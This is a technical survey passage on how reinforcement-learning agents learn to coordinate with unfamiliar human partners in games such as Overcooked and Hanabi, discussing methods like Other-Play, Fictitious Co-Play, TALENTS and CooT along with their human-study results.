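$$J_{OP}(\pi^1,\pi^2) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy with the labels changed. Suppose the two players choose an ordinary lever with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. After a random relabelling, two ordinary choices match one time in nine, so

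$$J_{OP} = \frac{q_1 q_2}{9} + 0.9\,(1-q_1)(1-q_2)$$

Always choosing ordinary levers now scores 0.11, as it would with a stranger, and always choosing the odd one scores 0.9.

Simple learning could still miss the better solution, even though the objective scores it highest. If the partner picks ordinary levers more than 89% of the time, an agent raises its score by picking them more often too. An agent that starts by choosing among all ten levers at random picks an ordinary one 90% of the time, so small learning steps would lead it toward a score of 0.11.

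In larger games, the designer picks one relabelling at random for each practice game. Hanabi's five colours can be renamed in 120 ways. A private code in which "red" means "play your newest card" stops working if the partner may see the same hint as "blue".

### What relabelling leaves behind

Other-Play can't help if nothing distinguishes one solution from the others. In the two-car example, swapping left and right leaves the game unchanged. Every pair of policies then scores exactly 0.5, so training has nothing to improve. That is the correct result for drivers with no shared custom. But people do have one, and an agent can't discover it by relabelling left and right.

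The designer must also know the relabellings in advance. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that Overcooked has no set of them that works in every kitchen. "Up" and "down" may be interchangeable in a kitchen whose two halves mirror each other, but not in others. The paper's own version of Other-Play swaps two ingredients that play the same role in the recipes, which only works in kitchens with such a pair.

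Some conventions stay the same under every relabelling. Suppose the two cars meet twice and happen to choose the same side the first time. They can pass safely again if both repeat their choice or if both switch. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" changes neither rule, so two training runs may learn different ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a two-stage version of the lever game. It proves that Other-Play is suboptimal in this game unless all its runs settle on the same class of equivalent solutions, and it adds a tie-breaking rule to make them do so.

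### Off-belief learning

A Hanabi player who receives a hint $a$ updates the probability of each possible hand $h$:

$$P(h \mid a) \propto P(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

In self-play, $\pi$ is the policy the pair is still learning. A small accidental link between red hints and playable cards changes how the partner responds to red hints, which makes the link worth strengthening.

*Off-belief learning*, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2021, breaks this loop. The agent interprets past moves as if they came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, but assumes that both players will follow the policy being learned from now on. Suppose a player's newest card has a 30% chance of being playable. Under the private code, a red hint about a different card would raise this to 100%. At level 1, $\pi_0$ moves at random, so it would give that hint about equally often whether or not the newest card is playable.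 The probability therefore stays at about 30%, and the hint conveys only its literal content.

At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 player had made them. A level-1 player gives hints whose literal content is useful, so it is more likely to point out a playable card. If it gives a certain hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, the hint raises the probability that the card is playable from 30% to 72%. Each higher level interprets past moves in the same way, using the level below it. Conventions then develop from the literal meaning of hints instead of accidents of training, and in theory all runs at a given level produce the same policy. This resembles level-k reasoning, except that a level-k player expects its partner to stay at the lower level in future moves too.

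Some agents trained this way got high ratings in Siu and colleagues' larger Hanabi study, but the method depends on moves having some literal content, which they lack in some games.

### Hints that resemble what they refer to

In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) designed a game in which hints have no literal meaning. A hinter and a guesser each hold five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players can see all the cards, but only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one card from their own hand as a hint, and both players score 1 if the guesser picks a card identical to the target.

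People find the game fairly natural. To indicate 2A, they show a 2A if they have one, and otherwise a card with a 2 or an A. They can also reason by exclusion. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. If the hinter shows 3C, the guesser can infer that the hinter means 2A, because 1B would have been the obvious hint for 1B. This works even though 3C and 2A have nothing in common.

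An ordinary network has trouble detecting such similarities because it receives the cards as input and outputs a list of values, one per action, so an action is only a position in the list. Ma and colleagues instead described the action in the same terms as the cards and gave the network both descriptions. The network uses *attention*, which compares its inputs with one another, and outputs the value of that action. The agents learned by ordinary self-play. Random guessing scores about 0.28.

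| Agent | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Other-Play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Action features, all runs | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Action features, "similar" group | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Action features, "dissimilar" group | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Off-belief learning stayed at chance level. If the guesser assumes that hints are random, it ignores them. The hinter then has no reason to choose one hint over another, so the next level cannot improve on chance either.

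The runs with action features fell into two groups. In one, agents showed the card most similar to the target, and in the other they showed the least similar card. Agents from different groups scored close to zero together, which would produce the overall average of 0.37 if the groups were roughly equal in size. The network design reduced a huge number of private codes to two, but which of the two a run learned through self-play was still arbitrary.

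Ten students then played, first as hinters and later as guessers for each other's hints. Pairs of students scored 0.75, and agents from the "similar" group scored 0.77 when they guessed from the same hints. These agents picked the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games. Training used no human data, but the researchers used their knowledge of people to choose which group to test. In four test scenarios, agents from the "dissimilar" group gave the human-like hint at most 9% of the time.

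### Fictitious Co-Play

If designers can't remove the arbitrary choices, they can prepare an agent for partners who have made them differently. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple way to do this in Overcooked, called *Fictitious Co-Play*:

1. They train 32 agents in self-play, which differ only in their random starting weights.
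2. They keep three versions of each agent: untrained, fully trained, and the version that earned about half the final reward. This gives a partner pool of 96.
3. They freeze the pool and train a new agent with partners drawn from it at random.

If $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool, the new agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi_p)\right]$$

so it learns the best response to the pool as a whole. Freezing the partners matters because agents that train together tend to adopt the same way of playing. A frozen partner can't adapt, so the new agent has to.

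Memory lets the agent adapt to its partner during a game. If half the drivers in a pool keep left and half keep right, an agent that can't remember its last encounter passes safely only half the time. An agent with memory can see which side its partner takes at the first meeting and match it afterwards. Strouse and colleagues' agents had this kind of memory.

To test which kinds of variety helped, they removed the partners' earlier versions, or varied the size of the partners' networks and whether they had memory. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game across the five standard kitchens.

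| Test partner | All three versions | Fully trained only | All three, varied networks | Fully trained only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the weaker versions of the partners cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. The number of partners mattered less. An agent trained with all three versions of four partners delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, far more than one trained with only the fully trained versions of 32 partners. Deliveries rose to 10.6 with all three versions of 32 partners and hardly changed when more were added.

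Differences in the partners' skill therefore seem to have helped more than differences in their conventions, at least with this proxy. One reason may be that people often stand still in Overcooked, while fully trained self-play agents rarely do. The weaker partners in the pool gave the agent practice with a cook who isn't moving.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. After every two games, they said which partner they preferred and how strongly. The agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play delivered the most soups overall (p < 0.001 against every other agent), and in each kitchen it did about as well as the others or better. As with the proxy, the version trained without the weaker partners did significantly worse.

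Participants also preferred this agent to all the others, though its lead over the agent trained with a human clone was narrow (p = 0.047). In two kitchens, *Asymmetric Advantages* and *Forced Coordination*, they sometimes preferred another agent. Its behaviour in the logs may partly explain why it was a good partner. It spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except *Forced Coordination*, which suggests that people blocked it less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

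The comparison was not a strong test of what human data can do. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as many as the 12 to 17 that Carroll and colleagues had used for their clones. (Strouse's paper reports 12,000 steps per kitchen against Carroll's 18,000, but five games of 1,200 steps make 6,000, so the 12,000 probably counts each player separately.) When Liang and colleagues later made the same comparison in two kitchens, the clone-trained agent performed better.

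The size of the pool limits the method in games with many conventions. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's signalling task, 32 training runs would cover less than half a percent of the 6,840 possible codes. Adding runs doesn't help if they all converge on the same choice, as they did in the Stag Hunt. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games may need an unrealistically large pool, and suggest generating variety automatically.

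### Partners that differ on purpose

*Maximum-entropy population training* rewards the partners for being different. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, give its objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t + \alpha H\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average policy of the pool, $H$ is its entropy (how unpredictable its actions are), and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If half the cooks always turn left in some situation and the other half always turn right, the average policy is a coin toss and the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible value for two actions.

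But the bonus is just as high if every cook tosses a coin, even though the partners then don't differ at all. A better measure of variety subtracts the average entropy of the individual policies from the bonus, which gives 0.69 for the divided pool and 0 for the coin-tossers. Zhang and colleagues used this measure on pools of eight agents. Across five kitchens, the maximum-entropy pools averaged 0.336, and pools that varied only in their random starting weights averaged 0.309. In *Forced Coordination*, two members of the maximum-entropy pool behaved almost identically.

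All these partners are still trained to deliver as many soups as possible, but people may have other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook only onions, and so did the agent trained with them. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot and made the soup worthless.

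Their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play* (HSP), gives each partner a private reward:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = w \cdot \phi(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $\phi$ records events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights $w$ set the partner's reward or penalty for each one. Suppose an onion soup takes 30 steps, a tomato soup takes 45, and each is worth 20 points. A partner rewarded only for deliveries earns 0.67 points per step from onion soup and 0.44 from tomato soup. If it also gets 5 private points for each of the three tomatoes in a soup, tomato soup earns it 0.78 per step, so it will cook tomato soup.

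Yu and colleagues draw the private reward's weights at random and train two agents together, one to maximise the private reward and the other to maximise the ordinary reward. They add the first agent to a pool of partners unless its games contain much the same events as those of partners already in the pool. The final agent trains with this pool to maximise the ordinary reward, so it has to work out what each partner wants and adapt to it.

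They also prove that for any fixed policy there is some private reward that would lead to it. The proof doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent, and the weights can only represent preferences about events the designers listed. In their study with people, the agent earned more reward than the methods they compared it with, and participants rated it the most helpful.

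### Many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues varied the kitchen and left the partner alone. Their method, *cross-environment cooperation*, trains a single agent in self-play on a large number of computer-generated kitchens:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J_m(\pi, \pi)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the distribution of kitchens. A habit such as "step right, then down" is useless when the counter is somewhere else in the next game. The agent needs habits that work in most kitchens, such as going to a free pot or stepping around someone in the way, and people are more likely to share these. As Zhang and colleagues describe the results, this was enough for a self-play agent to work well with people in kitchens it had never seen. When Jha and colleagues tried to add varied partners, however, their standard networks did not perform well.

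*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) varies both the kitchen and the partner, favouring combinations that the agent finds difficult, as measured by low scores. The partners are frozen earlier versions of the agent, and the kitchens come from a set of 6,000. Earlier methods for competitive games used regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible result, but in Overcooked a regret-based method drifted toward easy kitchens. The researchers acknowledge that some low-scoring combinations are too hard to learn from.

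In a study with 20 people, the agent scored highest in four of five unfamiliar kitchens, but not in the hardest. The study compared it only with other methods for choosing training environments, so it doesn't show how the agent compares with one trained with a varied pool of partners.

Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety, in partners and in kitchens, in *Cross-Environment Co-Play* (CECP). They trained several self-play agents across generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of six of them as partners, and trained a new agent with these partners across the same range of kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. The task therefore pushes its network to track what the partner is doing. When the researchers removed the prediction task, the agents scored clearly lower with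 partners from other runs.

Seventy-three people played one 200-step game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens, *Coordination Ring* or *Counter Circuit*. Across the two kitchens, CECP scored significantly higher than the other five agents, which included Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and cross-environment cooperation. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while the single-kitchen methods had trained in the one used for the test. None of the six agents had trained with a partner that imitated people, so the study can't show whether human data would have helped.

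### Enough situations, or the right partners?

These results bear on the rival explanation for Carroll and colleagues' success with clones, that an agent needs to encounter a wide enough range of situations and its partner doesn't have to resemble people. The best evidence for this explanation so far is cross-environment cooperation, in which the agent trains only with copies of itself and still does well with people.

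But agents trained in varied situations can still learn conventions that unfamiliar partners don't share. In Zhang and colleagues' foraging game, two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals, and the goals move from game to game. Always choosing the goal further north would work wherever the goals are, as would always choosing the one further south, provided both agents follow the same rule. Agents trained by cross-environment cooperation handled new goal locations well with familiar partners, but with unfamiliar ones they scored about half as much as CECP. In Overcooked, such agents had all practised in a wide range of kitchens, yet when they stood in the same corner of *Coordination Ring* with an onion, some preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise.

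Training in more situations teaches an agent what its own actions lead to, but in self-play its partner always acts as a copy of the agent would. CECP's advantage over cross-environment cooperation suggests that agents also need experience with varied partners. The prediction task probably accounts for some of the advantage too.

Kang and colleagues' experiments provide more evidence. They tested several methods, including E3T, which trains an agent with a copy of itself that acts at random part of the time (30% in these tests). This produces unusual situations and takes little compute. The table gives each method's average score when its agents play with agents from other training runs of the same method.

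| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| E3T (random actions) | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Training with a partner that sometimes acted randomly helped a lot in two kitchens, but not in *Counter Circuit* or *Cramped Room*. Partners with consistent habits of their own were more useful in all four. A partner that sometimes acts randomly still follows the agent's own conventions the rest of the time.

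*State blocking*, Kang and colleagues' method, produces partners with different habits by making some situations unattractive to them. It picks a situation $\tilde{s}$ from earlier games and reduces the partner's reward the closer it gets to that situation:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner still wants to deliver soup, so it learns another way to do it. One network plays all these partners, with the blocked situation as part of its input, so the designers don't need to train a pool. The agent itself practises partly with copies of itself and partly with blocked partners, and it isn't told what is blocked.

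Blocking something essential, such as picking up a dish, would make the partner useless. The method therefore measures how much blocking each situation lowers the expected reward, $\Delta V$, and chooses which to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\Delta V)$. During training, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, so harmful blocks become rarer. In *Counter Circuit*, an agent trained without blocked partners scored 38 when paired with agents from other runs. An agent trained only with blocked partners scored 69, and one trained with both kinds of partner scored 168.

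State blocking did even better in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

Forty people then each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five standard kitchens, without knowing which method had produced their partner. The state-blocking agent scored highest in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated it highest for how well they had worked together. This evidence is broader than that for CECP, which Zhang and colleagues tested with people in only two kitchens.

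However, Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each kitchen, and some rival methods had less favourable conditions. The maximum-entropy pool had only four members. Cross-environment cooperation trained on the five standard kitchens instead of a large generated set, which removes most of the variety the method relies on. The study also left out CECP, HSP and agents trained with human clones. It therefore supports state blocking as a way to train partners for a known kitchen, but not as a replacement for human data or for training across many kitchens.

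## Inferring a partner's strategy or goal during the task

Training with varied partners prepares an agent for many kinds of people, but the agent still has to find out which kind it is working with. Suppose half of all cooks prefer to fill pots and the other half prefer to serve. A pair delivers 10 soups per game if the agent does the job its partner leaves, and 4 if both go for the same job. The pair averages 7 soups if the agent always does the same job, and 10 if it knows its partner's preference from the start. If the agent guesses for the first tenth of the game and learns the preference by watching its partner, the pair averages about 9.7.

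In general, the most an agent can gain from knowing its partner's type $k$ is

$$\sum_k p_k \max_\pi J(\pi, k) \;-\; \max_\pi \sum_k p_k J(\pi, k)$$

where $p_k$ is how common the type is and $J(\pi,k)$ is the expected return with it. The gain can be small. A cook who does a little of everything might deliver 9 soups with either type, so knowing the type would add only one more. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, point out that training with varied partners can therefore produce an agent that does reasonably well with all of them while ignoring what they do.

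An agent that does adapt repeats three steps. It observes an action $a_t$, updates its belief $b_t(k)$ about the partner, and responds. The update is Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(k) \propto b_t(k)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, k)$$

Inverse planning and Bayesian Delegation use the same loop to infer goals and sub-tasks. Here the hypotheses are strategies, meaning different ways to pursue a goal both partners already know.

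### TALENTS: a list of strategies learned from play

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, introduced TALENTS, an agent that builds its list of possible strategies from simulated games. A longer paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), describes the training in three stages:

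1. *Learning a space of strategies.* Agents from a partner pool play each other. From the recordings, a variational autoencoder like GAMMA's learns to summarise each player's style as a list of numbers, which it uses to predict the player's next few actions. Players who behave alike therefore get similar lists.
2. *Grouping the strategies.* A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts the lists into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups that gives the cleanest separation, judged by how much closer each point lies to its own group than to the next nearest.
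3. *Training a response to each group.* In every practice game, the decoder generates a partner from one group, and the agent knows which group it is. The agent's network gives each action a score, then adds an adjustment specific to that group.

The adjustment is the same in every situation, so it can make the agent more likely to wash dishes in general, but it can't limit that change to when the pot is full. It is still useful because the agent chooses among high-level actions such as "pick up a plate" instead of single steps.

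During a real game, nobody tells the agent which group its partner belongs to. Each group $c$ predicts the partner's next action, and the agent changes the group's weight $w_c$ according to how well it predicted:

$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c \exp(-\eta\,\ell_c), \qquad \ell_c = -\log P(a_t \mid s_t, c)$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is exactly Bayes' rule. The *fixed-share* algorithm then takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the $K$ groups:

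$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The agent responds to the group with the largest weight.

The sharing step matters when people change strategy. Suppose there are two groups, and every action of a partner who follows strategy A is four times as likely under A as under B. After 100 such actions, the odds in favour of A are $4^{100}$ to 1. If the partner now switches to B, plain Bayesian updating needs 101 actions before B becomes more probable than A. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight of B never falls below about 0.7%, and B becomes more probable after four actions.

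The algorithm comes with a guarantee about its *regret*, which in this setting is its total prediction loss minus that of the best sequence of groups chosen in hindsight. If the sequence has $m$ segments, the regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\left(m\ln K + m\ln\frac{T}{m}\right)}$$

For a fixed number of switches, this bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. The algorithm's losses are errors in predicting the partner, and better predictions don't always lead to more soup. The bound therefore doesn't establish the longer paper's conclusion that, with a new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar known strategy.

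TALENTS was tested in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire. The table gives average scores with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners. All three agents learned from the same pool, whose members had private preferences like those in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. The plain best-response agent trained directly with the pool.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
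|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In the Ring kitchen, the choice of pool mattered as much as inference. With a Fictitious Co-Play pool, the plain best response scored only 289, while TALENTS scored 596. With the pool that had private preferences, the plain best response scored almost as well as TALENTS, though the test partners also had private preferences, which favours that pool. In Forced Coordination, both methods that generate partners did worse. The researchers suspect many of the generated partners were too unskilled for the agent to earn any reward with them, and their training schedule picked such partners more often.

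When the partner was replaced halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without the sharing step kept its first inference about the partner's strategy and scored lower in the second half.

Both papers report the same study with people. The researchers recruited 119 participants, who each played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, one round with each agent. They slowed the agents to a human pace. The type of agent affected the score (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust, but only the differences from the plain best response were significant.

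The reported statistics suggest that the researchers analysed scores from about 86 participants and ratings from about 64, after removing inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The study can't show how much of the advantage came from inference during the game, because TALENTS and the other agents had also trained differently. Only the simulated games tested the sharing step separately.

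### Adapting from recent games without a list

CooT (Coordination Transformer) works without a list of strategies. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, start with 36 pairs of simulated players. One player in each pair has private preferences, and the other has learned the best response to it. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then receives recordings of several games from one pair, plus a situation from elsewhere in the data. It learns to predict what the best-response player would do there:

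$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\hat{a} \mid s, C)$$

where $C$ is the set of recorded games and $\hat{a}$ is the best-response player's action. Because the situation doesn't continue any of the recorded games, the network can't succeed by extending a sequence. It has to work out from the games how this partner behaves.

CooT starts with an empty record for each new partner and adds each game after it ends, keeping only the last five. The network doesn't change, so all the adaptation comes from the record it receives as input, which is called *in-context learning*. Longer records made performance worse, apparently because the older games no longer described the current partnership.

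TALENTS updates its estimate of its partner's strategy after every action, so it can change course within a game, whereas CooT mostly adapts from one game to the next. Averaged over five kitchens, CooT improved during its first 15 games with a new simulated partner. When the researchers suddenly replaced the partner, CooT took between one and six games to recover. A designer can look up which strategy TALENTS currently assigns to its partner. CooT provides no such label but, unlike TALENTS, isn't limited to a fixed number of strategies.

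The TALENTS and CooT papers both question methods that compress a new partner's behaviour into a short numerical description and act on it. The TALENTS paper argues that people's play differs too much from the training data for an encoder to summarise it reliably, so TALENTS compares its predictions with the partner's actions instead. In the CooT experiments, two agents that relied on such summaries averaged 40 and 36 points, compared with 56 for ordinary Hidden-Utility Self-Play and 69 for CooT. Continuing to train the Hidden-Utility agent on its games with the new partner barely helped, because a few dozen games are too few for that kind of learning.

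Thirty-six people then played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents in *Coordination Ring*.

| Agent | Score with simulated partners | Score with people | People who chose it as the best partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 18 |
| Maximum-entropy training | 40.3 | 53.0 | 8 |
| Imitation of best responses | 26.2 | 51.0 | 5 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 40.5 | 5 |

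People clearly preferred CooT. The evidence that it scored higher is weaker, because the reported uncertainty in its average score (±9.5) is almost as large as its lead over the second-best agent. People's ratings of how well the two agents adapted were also close, at 3.1 and 2.9.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) divide the agent's work between two policies in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*. A manager policy with memory observes the partner and picks one of up to six skills, which a second policy carries out. Without an incentive to differ, such skills often become copies of each other, so the researchers add a reward equal to the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour under the current skill and its average behaviour over all skills.

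Twenty-four people played with this agent and with an earlier two-level agent. The new agent scored higher in all five standard kitchens, for example 118 against 80 in *Cramped Room* and 35 against 20 in *Forced Coordination*. The paper reports gains of 22 to 47%, but its average scores imply gains of 30 to 75%.

### When both partners adapt

All these agents learned with partners that never change in response to them. People do change, and adaptation on both sides can prevent coordination. Suppose two drivers have just chosen opposite sides of the road. Before they meet again, the agent switches sides with probability $s$ and the person with probability $r$. They will agree if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

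$$s(1-r) + r(1-s)$$

When two partners trying to match have picked different options out of two, they never agree if both always switch, because each takes the other's last choice. They also never agree if neither switches. If each tosses a coin, they agree half the time. Agreement is certain only if one always switches and the other never does, so the pair needs a leader and a follower. If a trained agent cannot adapt, the person has to follow, and the pair settles on the agent's habit whether or not it is a good one.

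*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives a robot a model of how readily a person follows its lead. The two carry a table through a doorway and can turn it either way, but one way is better. When they disagree, the person switches to the robot's choice with probability $\alpha$, called their *adaptability*. The model assumes that people base this decision only on the last few steps. The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so it infers the value from the person's reactions.

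For example, suppose people have an adaptability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and both are equally common. The better way of turning the table is worth 12 points and the person's preferred way 8. Insisting once more costs 1 point, and if the person refuses, the robot gives in. Insisting is then worth

$$12\alpha + 8(1-\alpha) - 1 = 7 + 4\alpha$$

which is more than 8 if $\alpha$ is above 0.25. At first the expected adaptability is 0.5, so the robot insists. A single refusal makes it 90% likely that the person is the stubborn kind, and the expected adaptability falls to 0.18, so the robot gives in. In experiments with people, teams worked more effectively with a robot that used this kind of model than with one that only adapted to the person, and people's trust in the robot did not suffer.

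In this model, the designers specify how people adapt. Biswas and colleagues instead train partners that adapt. Their method, NestRL, builds up levels of players in a kitchen where two cooks must agree on one of three salads without talking:

- Level-0 players follow hand-written rules, such as always making the tomato salad.
- Level-1 players train with fixed level-0 players, so they learn to recognise a partner's salad and go along with it.
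- The level-2 agent trains with fixed level-1 players, so it learns how its own actions change what an adaptive partner does.

The players at each level stay frozen while the next level trains, so the two levels can't develop a private code together. Biswas and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no arbitrary signals emerge. One strong assumption is that a single policy can do as well with every partner as if it had known from the start which partner it had. This is possible only if the policy can identify its partner without hurting its performance.

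Level-1 players learned to wait, committing to a salad after their partner in 85.5% of games. The level-2 agent trained with partners that wait, and it learned to lead. It committed first in 79.6% of games, and its partner followed in most of those. When each partner could make only some of the salads, the agent picked up one ingredient and held it to see how its partner reacted. If the partner couldn't use that ingredient, the agent switched to another salad 61% of the time, but only 21% of those switches ended in success.

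With unfamiliar adaptive partners, the agent succeeded in 82% of games, compared with 63% when the same network trained only with level-0 players. Nested training also improved all five other network designs tested, and three of them then outperformed NestRL's own. The order of training therefore seems to matter more than network design. But the test partners were also level-1 players, trained in the same way from different random seeds, which favours an agent that has practised with such players.

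The study with 25 people is a better test. They played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, an agent that adapts by identifying which of its training partners a new partner resembles. Teams with NestRL completed 79.6% of their salads, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE (p = .024). Success rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. People also found NestRL more adaptive and felt less rushed with it.

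The three salads earned the same reward, so people lost no reward by following the agent. If a person had wanted a particular salad, an agent that commits first could have improved efficiency but given them the wrong salad.

### What people learn from feedback

Research on human-AI teams more generally has a related gap, in that it underestimates the role of human learning. Earlier research found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Rieger and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies behind this finding to examine whether the participants had been able to learn.

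Berger notes in *1. Projects* that only 10 of the 74 studies gave people feedback. In another review, only 5 of 124 did. Studies with feedback tended to report better results for the team. A person who never finds out whether the AI was right can't learn when to rely on it. The institute concludes that the earlier verdict was too pessimistic. But with only 10 such studies, other differences between them and the rest could explain part of the result.

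In Overcooked, people see immediately whether a soup gets delivered, so they can learn about their partner without an explanation. This is a reason to limit how much an agent adapts, because if it changes its behaviour every few seconds, what a person learned about it a minute ago may no longer be true.

### Letting people set the agent's behaviour

Instead of inferring what a person wants from a partner, an agent can let them choose. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained a single Overcooked policy that takes three settings as input, one each for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it. Each setting $\omega_k$ adds a private reward to the reward for soup:

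$$r' = R + \sum_k \omega_k\,\phi_k$$

where $\phi_k$ is 1 when the agent does job $k$ and 0 otherwise. Hidden-Utility Self-Play uses similar rewards to produce practice partners. Here the person gets the controls: a setting of 1 encourages the job, 0 is neutral and −1 discourages it. Training drew the settings at random, so copies of the agent also met many different partners.

In the first experiment, 59 people played with this adjustable agent and with an ordinary self-play agent. The adjustable agent's settings were all neutral and hidden from the players. In four of the five kitchens, people delivered more soups with the adjustable agent and preferred it. The exception was *Forced Coordination*, where one cook does all three adjustable jobs, so the settings did not vary the other cook's behaviour.

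The second experiment tested seeing the settings separately from controlling them. Each of 116 people played with an agent they could adjust, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one whose settings were hidden. McDonald and Gonzalez compared people's ratings on a 21-step scale, adjusting for the score, the kitchen and the settings.

| Compared with hidden settings | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
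|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Adjustable | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Seeing the agent's settings was enough to make it more predictable, but people found it more effective and enjoyable only when they could control the settings. Control increased enjoyment about as much as delivering one more soup did. People were most likely to choose the adjustable agent as their partner for the last round.

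In three kitchens, people tended to choose settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some performance for a partner with one clear job. But people judged the agent more harshly for ignoring settings they had chosen themselves, so controls that work poorly may be worse than having no controls.

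### When only the person knows the goal

So far both partners have known what counts as success. An *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption. It is a common-payoff game between a person and an agent, with the reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R;\, \theta)$$

where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the agent's actions. The parameter $\theta$ describes what the person wants, and only the person knows it. The agent starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and receives the same reward as the person, although it can't see it. It therefore has a reason to find out what the person wants before it acts.

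Suppose a helper doesn't know whether a cook is making onion or tomato soup. Fetching the right ingredient saves 10 steps and fetching the wrong one loses 10, so guessing immediately gains nothing on average. If the helper waits one step and the cook's next movement makes one soup 88% likely, fetching that soup's ingredient saves 7.6 steps on average, or 6.6 after subtracting the wait.

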